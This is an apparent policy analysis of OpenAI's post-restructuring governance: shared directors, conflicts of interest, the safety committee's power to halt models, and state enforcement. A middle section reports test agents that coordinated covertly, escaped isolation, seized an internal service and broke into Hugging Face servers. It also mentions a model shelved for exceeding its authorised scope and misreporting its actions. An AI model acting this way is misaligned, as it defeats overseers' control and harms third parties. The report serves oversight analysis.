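Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. The last column lists business ties that Not For Private Gain identified in September 2026.

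| Foundation director | Joined | Votes on OpenAI Group's board | Business tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam D'Angelo | 2018 | Yes | Runs Quora, a major OpenAI customer |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | November 2023 | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Rejoined March 2024 | Yes | Chief executive of OpenAI; invests in its partners and suppliers |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | March 2024 | Yes | None listed |
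| Nicole Seligman | March 2024 | Yes | None listed |
| Paul Nakasone | June 2024 | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | August 2024 | No, observer only | None listed |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | January 2025 | Yes | Founded a partner in a $30 billion AI data-centre fund |
| David Vélez | July 2026 | Yes | Runs Nubank, an OpenAI customer |
| Robin Vince | July 2026 | Yes | Runs the bank BNY, an OpenAI customer |
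| Paul Christiano | September 2026 | No, observer only | Joined after the list was compiled |

These directors are experienced. Desmond-Hellmann ran the Gates Foundation for six years, Nakasone led the National Security Agency, and Seligman was Sony's general counsel. When the OpenAI Foundation announced the July appointments of Vélez and Vince, it praised their leadership of global institutions and their philanthropy. Vince had also been chief risk officer at Goldman Sachs. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI adds Nubank CEO David Vélez and BNY Mellon CEO Robin Vince* (2026) linked the appointments to OpenAI's planned stock-market listing, which fits both men's backgrounds in finance.

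Christiano's background is closer to the Foundation's safety role. From 2017 to 2021 he led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend, and he later founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Foundation says he will recuse himself there from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations. He joined the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee as well as its board.

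The OpenAI Report Card suggested that Christiano's appointment was a public-relations move, because it followed an uproar over safety at OpenAI. That may explain the timing, but it is little evidence of how he will vote. In November 2025, Not for Private Gain had asked the Foundation to appoint an independent director with expertise in safety and security, and Christiano fits that description well. The Report Card's stronger objection is that, even with Christiano, directors who also serve the company outnumber the rest nine to two.

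### A director with two duties

Suppose OpenAI Group is about to list its shares, and its bankers say investors will pay more if the Foundation accepts weaker Class N rights. A director of OpenAI Group could weigh the higher price against the mission and support the change, but a director of the Foundation could support it only if it served the mission. Nine people sit on both boards, so they would have to judge the proposal under both standards and would in effect be on both sides of the negotiation.

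Delaware lets people serve on two boards, but they owe each company their full loyalty. The leading case is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983), in which Signal bought out the other shareholders of its subsidiary UOP for $21 a share. Two men who sat on both boards had used UOP's information to work out that Signal could profitably pay up to $24, and they never told UOP's independent directors. The Supreme Court of Delaware held that serving on both boards did not weaken the men's duty to either company. Such directors must be able to prove that a deal is fair or stay out of it entirely. The court suggested that UOP could have formed a committee of outside directors to bargain on its behalf.

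The Foundation would have trouble making a decision if all nine shared directors stayed out of it. Delaware's default rule requires a majority of a board's members to take part for a meeting to be valid, a minimum called a quorum. The Foundation's quorum is six, and only two directors would be left.

Section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law lets conflicted directors count towards the quorum while the others decide whether to approve the deal. Since a 2025 amendment, if most of the board has a conflict, the section protects the deal only if a committee of at least two disinterested directors approves or recommends it. Without that protection, the directors may have to prove in court that the deal was fair.

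The second nonprofit-only seat therefore matters more than the count of nine to two suggests. Kolter could not have formed such a committee alone, but he and Christiano can, and they could hire their own bankers and lawyers to bargain with OpenAI Group over a listing or a large contract. The shared directors might reply that sitting on both boards does not give them a conflict in every deal, and a court would look at the particular relationship. But the Foundation's board would be in a stronger position if it used the committee.

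Section 144 is less useful when directors do nothing. If OpenAI Group's board neglected the mission, the Foundation's remedy would be to replace that board's members. If all eleven Foundation directors voted, Kolter and Christiano would need the support of four colleagues who also sit on the OpenAI Group board.

On safety and security, the two duties should lead to the same decision, because OpenAI Group's directors, like the Foundation's, must consider only the mission. A shared director who voted to release a dangerous model could not justify the vote by citing shareholders' interests. The conflict is sharper over issues such as lobbying, the terms of a stock market listing, and how much help the company gives the Foundation.

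Directors who sit on both boards attend the company's meetings, so they know far more about its products than the board of 2023 apparently did. Directors can also get that information as observers. Kolter and Christiano can attend OpenAI Group's board meetings in that role, without a vote or a second duty, and the Foundation could give more of its directors the same role.

### What the safeguards can do

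The California Attorney General obtained four promises meant to keep directors' judgment independent, and Delaware obtained close equivalents, but all of these promises leave important choices to OpenAI.

Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they may not be employees or managers and must have "no relationship or interest that could compromise their judgment". The standard is demanding, but OpenAI Group's own board decides who meets it.

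Altman is the only manager on the nine-member board, so eight directors would be independent if employment were the only test. If any business tie in the table disqualified a director, only Desmond-Hellmann, Nakasone and Seligman would be independent, two short of a majority. OpenAI keeps its promise only if at least two of the five outside directors with business ties count as independent. It has treated Taylor and D'Angelo as independent directors in the past.

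Some of these ties matter more than others. BNY is a large bank with many suppliers, and Vince's career hardly depends on one AI contract. Sierra builds its products on OpenAI's models, so a change in their price or availability could affect Taylor's company directly. An attorney general could ask OpenAI Group's board to explain its decision about each director. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the standard it uses and the names of the directors it considers independent.

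The promise also applies only to the company's board. The memorandum does not require the Foundation's board to have an independent majority, even though the Foundation's directors must be able to stand up to the company.

OpenAI Group must also have committees for audit and risk, executive pay, and nominations and governance, each made up entirely of independent directors. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly said who sat on them. Shopifreaks reported that Vince had joined the audit committee, but the Foundation's announcement did not mention this. If the report is right, OpenAI Group's board has decided that a director can run one of the company's customers and still be independent.

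The Foundation alone appoints OpenAI Group's directors, but the nominations committee that suggests candidates belongs to OpenAI Group. If the Foundation accepts whatever the committee suggests, the company's directors will be choosing their own colleagues, and the Foundation's most important power will be a formality.

Directors who sit on both boards must take yearly training in their duties from OpenAI Group's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers who specialise in corporate and nonprofit governance. Good training could teach directors to ask which board is meeting, whose interests count there, and when to leave the room. But the compliance officer works for the company and may find it awkward to teach its directors how to vote against it. The lawyers would be a better choice to lead the sessions, especially if the Foundation hired them.

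By 28 October 2026 the Foundation needed a second director with no seat on OpenAI Group's board, and it met that deadline seven weeks early by appointing Christiano. The California memorandum reserves this place for a "current NFP director". The simpler reading is that the person must be a Foundation director when the deadline arrives. If "current" instead meant somebody already on the Foundation's board when OpenAI signed in October 2025, Christiano would not qualify, and one of the shared directors would have had to leave the company's board. The Delaware Department of Justice described its own version as requiring at least two directors who do not serve on both boards, which Christiano's appointment satisfies.

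### Directors who do business with OpenAI

Evidence from Musk's lawsuit, which went to trial in spring 2026, drew attention to directors' private investments. The OpenAI Report Card collected the main examples:

- About two months after the agreements with the states, OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with the chip maker Cerebras. Altman, Brockman and D'Angelo all owned shares in Cerebras.
- OpenAI was discussing buying electricity from the fusion company Helion Energy, in which Altman had a stake of about $1.7 billion.
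- Taylor's company, Sierra, was one of OpenAI's "Frontier Partners".

In all, Altman held more than $2 billion of investments in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. A committee of the House of Representatives has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission to look into his dealings before OpenAI lists its shares.

The Report Card calls this "a pattern of self-dealing", a stronger claim than its facts support. Owning part of a supplier creates a conflict of interest, but the contract may still be a good one. OpenAI needs chips and electricity, and few companies can supply them at the scale it wants. To judge the Cerebras contract, a reviewer would need to know whether Altman and D'Angelo disclosed their shares and stayed out of the decision, who negotiated the price, and what other chip makers offered.

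Altman's position is unusual because he owns no shares in OpenAI, according to Inside Philanthropy. Most founders lose money if their company overpays a supplier. Altman would not lose money as a shareholder, and he would gain if he owned part of the supplier. He has other reasons to want OpenAI to succeed, but this is still a strong argument for keeping him out of negotiations with any supplier he partly owns.

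When The Wall Street Journal examined Altman's investments in 2024, Taylor replied that Altman had been open about them and had followed OpenAI's policies. He said this before the Cerebras contract, and OpenAI has not published the details of its conflict-of-interest policy. Taylor also has a conflict through Sierra, so such assurances would be more convincing from a director without business ties.

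### What the Foundation has to work with

Most of the Foundation's directors have demanding jobs elsewhere, and they oversee a company with thousands of employees. To do this well, they need people who read the technical reports, question the engineers and tell the directors what the company has left out.

The Foundation's main source of help is meant to be a Support and Services Agreement, which covers its free access to OpenAI Group's staff and technology. The company cannot end the agreement without the Foundation's written consent. But of the eleven people who would settle a dispute over what the Foundation needs, nine also sit on the board of OpenAI Group, which would have to supply it. The agreement is not public, so outsiders do not know what the Foundation has asked for.

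Borrowed employees would also be poorly placed to check their own employer. An engineer on loan from OpenAI Group could explain how a model works, but might hesitate to recommend delaying it if managers there would later decide whether to promote them. The Foundation needs to hire and pay some of its own specialists for oversight.

The OpenAI Foundation has hired mainly for work other than overseeing the company. The first hires it announced, in March 2026, included a finance chief, Robert Kaiden, and a director of operations, Jeff Arnold. Others lead programmes on disease, AI resilience and help for nonprofits. Several came from the company: Arnold was an early employee, Wojciech Zaremba was a cofounder, and Anna Makanju was a vice president.

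In a later recruitment notice, the OpenAI Foundation called its team "still small" and said it was hiring for more than 20 roles. Its examples included a head of grant operations and a head of its Alzheimer's programme, but no role overseeing OpenAI Group. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff dedicated to that oversight.

The Foundation should be able to afford specialists. Twenty of them at $1 million a year each, including their equipment and outside help, would cost $20 million, or 2% of the $1 billion the Foundation planned to spend in a year.

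The Foundation also had no chief executive as of September 2026. It began looking for an executive director in March, and Inside Philanthropy described the job as running the philanthropy. Not for Private Gain called for a chief executive who was independent of the company and understood AI safety, and argued that Altman should be ineligible. Such a leader, working full-time, could raise problems between board meetings and would have no other employer to please, while someone hired only to manage grants would be less help.

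The Foundation most needs legal advice when it disagrees with the company. The company lawyer who signed the California memorandum for the nonprofit could not properly advise it on how to oppose the company. Not For Private Gain has asked whether the Foundation's board has its own counsel, and an attorney general could easily ask the same question at a regular meeting.

Taylor's trial testimony suggests why the Foundation has put so little into oversight. According to the transcript Not For Private Gain quotes, he indicated, when asked, that the Foundation had no staff dedicated to AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as "the part of OpenAI that does AI research and ensures safety".

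That answer is partly reasonable, since the company has the laboratories and even Not For Private Gain agrees that the Foundation was not designed to carry out safety research. But under the agreements with the states, the Foundation has to check the company's safety work and can overrule it. In September 2026, four months after Taylor testified, the Foundation announced that its safety committee governs safety practices across all of OpenAI. Taylor chairs both boards, so his view of the Foundation's job is likely to influence whom it hires. If he regards safety as the company's responsibility, he has little reason to build a staff that can tell the Foundation when the company is wrong.

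## Checking the safety committee's power to stop a model

After the recapitalization, the charity kept a direct say over only one part of OpenAI's operations, which is safety. OpenAI Group's directors may consider only the mission when they decide safety and security issues. The Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee can require precautions or stop the release of a model. The committee has delayed some releases, but its power to stop dangerous training or testing inside the company is less clear. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems.

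### The mission-only rule

Delaware normally requires a PBC's directors to balance several interests, but OpenAI Group's certificate removes that requirement for safety and security issues. Under the California Attorney General's memorandum, the directors must consider only the mission on these issues, not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest".

If a three-month delay would make a model safer but cost the company $2 billion in revenue, the directors must ignore the stockholders' loss. They also have no separate duty to weigh harm to customers or other companies, though a mission to benefit all of humanity would normally cover such harm.

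The rule's legal basis is section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law, which lets a company's certificate change the usual powers of its board. A stockholder could still argue that a certificate cannot remove a balancing duty that another section of Delaware law imposes. The agreements with the two states do not settle that question, because the stockholders did not sign them.

Under the rule, profit is not a valid reason to hurry, but directors can still argue that hurrying serves the mission. OpenAI told Bonta in 2025 that if it fell behind, AGI might end up with companies that had no charitable mission. A director who believed this could vote to release a risky model without mentioning stockholders. An outsider would struggle to distinguish that reasoning from commercial pressure, since the same release would raise money and keep OpenAI ahead.

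It is also uncertain which decisions the rule covers. Not For Private Gain pointed out in September 2026 that OpenAI had never publicly explained what it counts as "safety and security". The term must include the release of a powerful model. It should also include adopting a cheaper design that makes a model's reasoning harder to monitor, but a company could call that an engineering choice.

Finally, the rule binds directors, but employees make most safety decisions, often within hours. The memorandum does not require employees to set commercial interests aside, and they will do so only if the board turns the rule into instructions for staff.

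### What the committee can do

The nonprofit's board set out the committee's authority in a written resolution dated 15 September 2024. Altman left the committee that year. According to Fortune (2025), the committee had four members when the recapitalization closed, and all except the chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Kolter is a professor at Carnegie Mellon University.

The committee oversees OpenAI's safety practices in "model development and deployment". Oversight alone would let it ask questions and object, but not stop the company. The memorandum therefore also required the Foundation and the company to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security.

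The committee can also require specific precautions, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it. Those thresholds come from the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for measuring dangerous abilities, such as skill at hacking, and deciding what safeguards a model needs. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI safety leaders, assesses models under the framework and advises management. The committee can refuse a model that has passed every test, for example, because it thinks the tests are poor. This prevents the company from limiting the committee's power by setting lenient thresholds.

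To use these powers, the committee has to know what the company is doing. Its chair may attend all meetings of OpenAI Group's board and the board's committees. The chair also receives everything that the company's directors regularly receive, and anything else they get about AI safety and security. But if employees do not tell the directors about a problem, the chair will not learn of it through these rights.

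Kolter told reporters in November 2025 that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had, including the ability to "request delays of model releases". The memorandum uses the stronger word "require", a difference that would matter if the company refused a request.

### Does the power cover training and testing?

OpenAI had not published the 2024 resolution or the approval contract by early September 2026. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI had not confirmed that the contract was in force. Bonta's office should have a copy of the contract, because OpenAI promised to provide it promptly, along with any material amendments. The nonprofit must also notify the office before it materially changes the committee's authority.

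Without these documents, outsiders cannot be sure that the committee may stop a training run or an internal test. The power to halt a release is little help with a research model that nobody plans to release, but the committee's other powers probably cover such a model. Its oversight includes "model development", and its approval right applies to the company's safety actions in that area. Testing a model's hacking skills with some safeguards switched off is hard to describe as anything other than model development. The Delaware Department of Justice also called the committee "a critical decision maker" on safety for the whole OpenAI enterprise, which suggests that its powers should be read broadly.

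OpenAI's own rules also treat some decisions about development as safety decisions. According to Not For Private Gain, the company's Preparedness Framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally and requires the company to stop further development when a model reaches a critical level of danger.

The best argument for a narrower reading is that the memorandum makes the approval right "consistent with current practice" before the recapitalization. If the committee had only ever reviewed finished models shortly before release, OpenAI could argue that the contract gives the committee no power beyond such reviews.

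The timing of a review affects what the committee can achieve. By the time a model is ready for release, OpenAI may have spent a great deal on it, built products around it, and used it internally for months. A committee that first sees the model at that point can reject or delay it, but cannot undo any harm the model caused during testing.

### The delays Kolter described

The best evidence that the committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony on 12 May 2026 in the trial of Musk's lawsuit. According to the transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain, Kolter said that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models" and had caused delays many other times by asking for more information before its final review. Kolter also said that the company had not pushed back.

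This evidence was sworn, and delays can be expensive for a company racing its competitors. The informal delays are at least as informative as the two formal requests, because if OpenAI holds back a model until the committee's questions are answered, its staff must believe they need the committee's agreement.

But the quoted testimony leaves out which models the committee delayed, for how long, and why. It also doesn't show whether the delays came before or after the recapitalization, so they may not have resulted from the new contract. The lack of resistance could mean that the company respects the committee, or that the committee has not yet asked for anything the company badly wanted to refuse.

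### The break-in at Hugging Face

Two months after Kolter testified, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The trouble began during training in May 2026, when an agent, an AI model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself, could not find a file it needed. It left a note for other agents on an internal service they used to install software. OpenAI had intended the agents to work separately, but others began leaving notes there too. By the end of May, agents had also found a way to access the internet.

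OpenAI later tested its models on ExploitGym, an evaluation of their ability to break into software, with some of the usual safeguards switched off to measure the models' full ability. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) discloses that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Almost all the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack were among those 198. Agents that were stuck looked for the answers elsewhere and reasoned that Hugging Face might have them.

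The safety committee could not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by refusing to approve a product, because the main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and around 700 joined the attack, according to Not For Private Gain. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of code, according to OpenAI's technical report.

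The table lists the main points where someone might have stopped the agents. The last column applies if the committee's powers cover internal testing.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew, as far as OpenAI has disclosed | What the committee could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and reached the internet | An internal team saw some of it | Asked for an investigation and tighter isolation |
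| 27 June | Staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test and decided not to stop it | On-call responders | Required them to stop the test |
| 4–7 July | The shared service failed; OpenAI found that agents had taken it over, repaired it and resumed testing | Leaders of the incident response, who did not understand the significance of the messages | Refused to approve the restart |
| 8–13 July | Agents got back onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Little, unless it had already set stricter rules for tests |
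| 19–21 July | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the tests, trace the attack to its models and disclose it | Executives | Overseen the response |
| After 21 July | OpenAI tightened its controls and paused some training | The committee, which received regular briefings | Required further precautions before training resumed |

OpenAI's first public statement, published on 21 July, said the company was regularly briefing the committee on its new controls (OpenAI, 2026). It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the agents' earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain could not establish this in September, after OpenAI had published its technical report, nor could it establish whether the committee had played any part in the decisions before the attack.

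The committee probably did not know enough to intervene. In early July, even the leaders of the incident response did not yet understand that agents were using a message board to work together, so they could not have warned the committee. A team had noticed the message board in May and could have raised a warning, but its observations did not reach those leaders in a form that made the danger clear.

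The decision on 27 June not to stop the test is the most striking in hindsight, because responders had by then linked the suspicious activity to the test and to agents using the software service as a message board. OpenAI's technical report does not explain why the on-call staff advised that stopping "was not required". But it would be unreasonable to expect a committee of part-time directors to review every security alert, since OpenAI's monitoring tools presumably produce many.

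The decision to restart the tests on 7 July is a better case for checking the committee's power. OpenAI had just found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal system, and it had at least a day to consider its next step. If the approval right covers internal testing, the company had a strong reason to ask for the committee's agreement before continuing. If the right does not cover such decisions, the charity's say over safety starts too late to prevent some of the most serious accidents.

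The committee might have approved the restart anyway. It had no known staff of its own, and the company's engineers believed they had fixed the problem. Still, a director could have asked how the agents were being monitored without understanding the technical details. OpenAI uses automated monitors that check a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but had not run them on these tests. The company later found that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face.

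The committee's main failure may therefore have come before any of these dates. It was responsible for overseeing OpenAI's safety practices, and the company was testing models with strong hacking skills, reduced safeguards and no such monitors. A reviewer should ask whether the committee knew about this arrangement and accepted it, which would point to poor judgment, or did not know, which would point to poor information.

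Not For Private Gain listed the mission-only rule as "potentially noncompliant" because of the incident. The public evidence for a breach is weak, because employees made the known decisions and nothing published shows that OpenAI Group's directors put stockholders first. The incident is better evidence that the company's safety practices and the oversight of them were inadequate.

### What the committee did afterwards

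On 24 July, OpenAI promised an investigation "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee", in a statement quoted by Fortune (2026). Four days later it wrote that it would go over the results with the committee and the Safety Advisory Group once the review was complete. A committee that oversees an investigation, rather than only hearing its results, can choose the questions, insist on seeing certain records and speak to employees without their managers present.

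OpenAI's technical report does not make clear which of these the committee did. It notes that the investigation and repairs went through the company's "established safety governance processes" and describes the committee's role in general terms. OpenAI did bring in outside investigators, and its report openly describes missed signals. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew on that report to describe several warnings the company had failed to act on. But the company's openness in the report is not evidence that the charity oversaw it independently.

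OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which models learn from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. This shows that stopping work before release is practical, even if expensive. OpenAI described the pause as its own decision and has not said that the committee required it.

### Two Astra models

The committee soon faced a difficult release. OpenAI had concluded that its next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level for hacking, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework did not yet specify safeguards for that level because OpenAI had planned to add them before any model reached it. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was rewriting the framework.

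OpenAI released Astra in early September. The committee has the final say on such releases, according to a TechCrunch report carried by the Ukrainian site InternetUA, so it presumably allowed this one. The written rules were still incomplete then, so the decision would have depended heavily on the committee's own judgment. The committee may have had good reasons, since OpenAI had added new safeguards and a released product has protections that the July tests lacked. TechCrunch reported that Kolter had not commented publicly on the recent safety incidents, and that OpenAI did not respond when asked what he thought of its approach to safety after them.

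Later that month OpenAI confirmed that it would not release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether it stayed within the scope of what it was authorised to do, and the other tested how it reported its own actions (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI had expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month.

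Shelving a nearly finished model is a real sacrifice, and both weaknesses were relevant to what had happened in July. But it is not clear whether the committee demanded the decision, agreed with it or heard about it afterwards. Managers may have withdrawn the model because they expected the committee to reject it, in which case the committee's power influenced them even though it wasn't used. They may equally have acted on the company's own tests alone. The decision is good evidence that OpenAI will sometimes stop a release, but only weakly supports the claim that the charity can make it do so.

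### Getting bad news to the committee

After the attack, OpenAI began writing clearer rules for responding when its models misbehave. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The planned rules also cover which incidents employees must escalate, which teams must respond, and who may stop or restart a test. The outline in OpenAI's technical report does not specify when anyone must tell the committee. A requirement to notify Kolter whenever agents escape a test environment would be simple to add and would not depend on what reached the company's board.

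The number of incidents makes such a rule more important. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed over the attack, alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Some of these cases may have been minor, but the committee would need to see all of them to notice a pattern.

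The committee's power to stop a model also depends on employees who are willing to report problems. In October 2026, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had just dismissed, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, wrote to the committee and two other groups. Two of them had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they warned that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. They denied leaking information or dealing improperly with outsiders. Whoever is right about the dismissals, the committee has good reason to find out whether the fear is real, because frightened employees are less likely to report the next escape.

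One risk the committee has to prevent is a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI. Christiano, who joined the committee, put that risk at about 4% within a year and 15% within three in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), but stressed that these were rough personal estimates. He thought developers should slow down where necessary, which would mean intervening well before release. He also wrote that the world should judge AI companies by "externally verifiable behavior and results". OpenAI could make this easier by publishing the 2024 resolution and the approval contract, with any trade secrets removed.

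## Monitoring the commitments and enforcing them

California and Delaware agreed not to block the recapitalization in return for promises about OpenAI's future conduct, so someone has to check that OpenAI keeps them. California Attorney General Rob Bonta said his office would be "keeping a close eye on OpenAI", as quoted in Not For Private Gain's *November Update*. The California memorandum gives his office regular meetings, a yearly public report, advance notice of a few major changes, and a way to pay outside experts. Bonta served a subpoena within the first year and sued OpenAI in November 2026.

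### What OpenAI has to tell the states

Members of the Foundation board's Mission & Strategy Committee must be available to meet Bonta's office twice a year. Senior executives of OpenAI Group must be available every quarter, and more often if needed. OpenAI must agree on an agenda with the office beforehand and provide timely information about its operations and its progress towards the mission. Delaware has a similar right to meetings.

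These terms leave the state's lawyers to decide which records to request and whom else to invite. The California Attorney General did not list any records that OpenAI must bring. The Foundation committee that attends is different from the Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a model. Kolter would find it hard to refuse an invitation from the state, but the memorandum does not require the safety committee to send anyone.

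Not For Private Gain found nothing public about when the meetings took place or what anyone discussed. If OpenAI kept to the schedule, Bonta's staff met its executives at least twice, and the Foundation's directors once, before the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Executives may have had little to tell Bonta's staff about the early warning signs, because the company had not yet understood them.

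The yearly report is the only part of this system that the public can see. OpenAI Group must publish reports that "demonstrate its progress toward its mission", a phrase that presupposes progress. The memorandum does not specify which topics the reports must cover, and it does not require an outside auditor. As Ebrahim points out, a public benefit corporation's board decides what to disclose about the company's benefits and harms. OpenAI could probably comply by publishing a list of products and grants.

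Not For Private Gain asked for much more. It called for the first report to define "safety and security" decisions, describe when the safety committee had used its powers, and explain how the committee learned of incidents. It also asked for figures on the staff and money the company had given the committee, so that outsiders could compare them from year to year.

OpenAI does not appear to have published its first report by early December 2026. The recapitalization closed on 28 October 2025, so the report was most naturally due by 28 October 2026. OpenAI could argue that the memorandum requires reports "at least annually" without giving a date, and that a report covering the company's first full calendar year would come out in early 2027. That reading is possible but generous to OpenAI. A missing report would be the easiest breach for a state to prove, because the state would not need internal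 documents.

### A notice from filing to decision

The 21-day notice gives the office a chance to act before a change happens. Suppose OpenAI Group is preparing to list its shares in 2027, and its bankers want the Foundation to appoint a majority of the company's directors instead of all of them. The Foundation must notify California before it consents to that change to the certificate.

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Effect under the memorandum |
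|---|---|---|
| Friday 5 March, 6 p.m. | The Foundation sends its notice | The notice arrives after 5 p.m., so it counts as received on Monday 8 March |
| Thursday 11 March | The office notices that the bankers' advice is missing | If the advice is a material fact, the notice is incomplete and the 21 days have not begun |
| Monday 15 March | The Foundation supplies the advice | The 21 days begin |
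| 15–26 March | The office hires a banker and a governance lawyer, and asks for board minutes | The Foundation must promptly provide material information and pay reasonable costs |
| 29 March–2 April | The office negotiates, objects or goes to court | An objection alone does not stop the change |
| Monday 5 April | The period ends | The Foundation may consent unless a judge has ordered it to wait |

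The rule about incomplete notices is the office's best protection against a rushed deal, but OpenAI could dispute whether the missing advice was material. The Foundation might then count the days from 8 March and consent on 29 March, a week before the office expected it to.

California would have difficulty getting a court order within the 21-day notice period. Its courts normally require 16 court days' notice before they hear a motion, and 21 calendar days contain at most 15 court days. The state would therefore need an emergency order, which means persuading a judge that serious harm would happen before a normal hearing. In the Hershey case, Pennsylvania's attorney general got an injunction 12 days after asking for one. To get an order that quickly, before the notice period ended, California's lawyers would need to have nearly finished their case by the middle of the period.

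The notice period would be more useful if the attorney general's office already knew about the proposed change. A stock-market listing takes months to prepare, and the state's lawyers can use the quarterly meetings to ask whether anyone has proposed changing the Foundation's rights. They could then find experts before the notice arrives, although the Foundation has to pay only for reviewing changes on the notice list.

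### What two groups of critics found

Two groups of campaigners have published assessments of OpenAI's first year under the agreements. Both groups had opposed the restructuring, and neither had access to OpenAI's internal records.

Not For Private Gain published a point-by-point table in September 2026. Tyler Whitmer, Vivian Dong and Ben Rashkovich of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology wrote it with Nathan Calvin and Brian McGrail of Encode AI. Both organisations are advocacy groups. The writers called the restructuring "a major loss for the public", so they had a reason to look for failures, but they gave OpenAI credit where they found evidence for it.

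| Rating in September 2026 | Commitments | Known change by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant (5) | California headquarters; control through Class N stock; unchanged mission; published Charter; safety committee's power to require precautions | None |
| Presumed compliant (8) | Directors' duties; charitable assets; consent rights; safety committee's status; its chair's access; meetings; notices; training | None |
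| Partially compliant (1) | Reducing risks to teenagers and others | None |
| Uncertain (1) | Governance policies and independent board committees | None |
| Potentially noncompliant (3) | Mission-only rule on safety; resources for the Foundation; independent majority on the company's board | California has sued over OpenAI's safety practices |
| To be determined (2) | Second nonprofit-only director; yearly report | Christiano has filled the seat; no report appears to be public |

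The group did not find a definite breach of any of the 20 commitments, but it could confirm compliance with only five. "Presumed compliant" means the group saw no sign of a breach, but an outsider probably wouldn't see one in private matters such as training and meetings.

Not For Private Gain's most useful finding concerns a document outside the agreements, the Frontier Governance Framework that OpenAI published in May 2026 to comply with California's AI safety law, SB 53, and with European rules. SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation when a developer fails to follow its own framework. According to Not For Private Gain, the new framework is weaker than OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. It omits the promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of danger, and it mostly covers models released outside the company.

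So OpenAI may have made its strongest safety promises in the document that is harder for the state to enforce. If OpenAI advertised the older framework and ignored it, California could still argue that the company misled the public, but the state would have to prove more than a breach of the framework.

The OpenAI Report Card followed in October. It is probably the work of the coalition EyesOnOpenAI. The Report Card cites a letter that its authors sent to Bonta in May 2026, and Russell's *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties* reported that EyesOnOpenAI had asked Bonta to investigate OpenAI's contract with Cerebras. The coalition wants an independent charity to take over the Foundation's assets, and a finding that the present structure has failed would support that demand.

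The Report Card concluded that OpenAI had "met the minimum requirements" on control but not the intent, mainly because nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also serve the company. It also accused OpenAI of removing safety from its mission and then dismantling its safety teams.

Some of the safety criticism goes beyond the evidence. The Report Card's summary claims that OpenAI dissolved four safety teams after the restructuring, but its fuller explanation says the closures took place over roughly two years, so some came before the agreement. The Report Card also claims that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the safety committee properly. The memorandum requires the company to give the Foundation the resources it reasonably needs, which might include committee staff, but it sets no staffing level.

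The two assessments disagree about the mission. Not For Private Gain rated the mission commitment compliant because the legal mission had not changed, while the Report Card cited the absence of the word "safely" from OpenAI's tax filing. Ebrahim told Fortune that without an explicit reference to safety, it would be hard to hold the two boards accountable for it. Both agreements mention safety repeatedly, however, and a judge could read those commitments directly. The omission would be a serious problem if the states had only the mission statement to rely on.

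The bigger disagreement is over what the states should do. Not For Private Gain considers the commitments weaker than the old structure but still important, and wants the attorneys general to enforce them. The Report Card says it was "never realistic" to expect OpenAI to put its mission ahead of profit under this arrangement. If that is right, enforcing every promise would still not make OpenAI put its mission first.

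Evidence from the first year does not settle this. Kolter's testimony that the safety committee had delayed models supports Not For Private Gain, though some of those delays may have come before the agreements. The Hugging Face attack could support either view, depending on whether the committee knew about the danger and did nothing or never heard about it. Only OpenAI's records can show which happened, and an attorney general can demand them.

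### The tools, from mildest to strongest

An attorney general who suspects a breach can start with a letter and, in an extreme case, ask a judge to take over supervision of the charity. Each step generally requires stronger evidence than the one before it.

| Tool | What the state must show | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Nothing | Whatever OpenAI agrees to provide |
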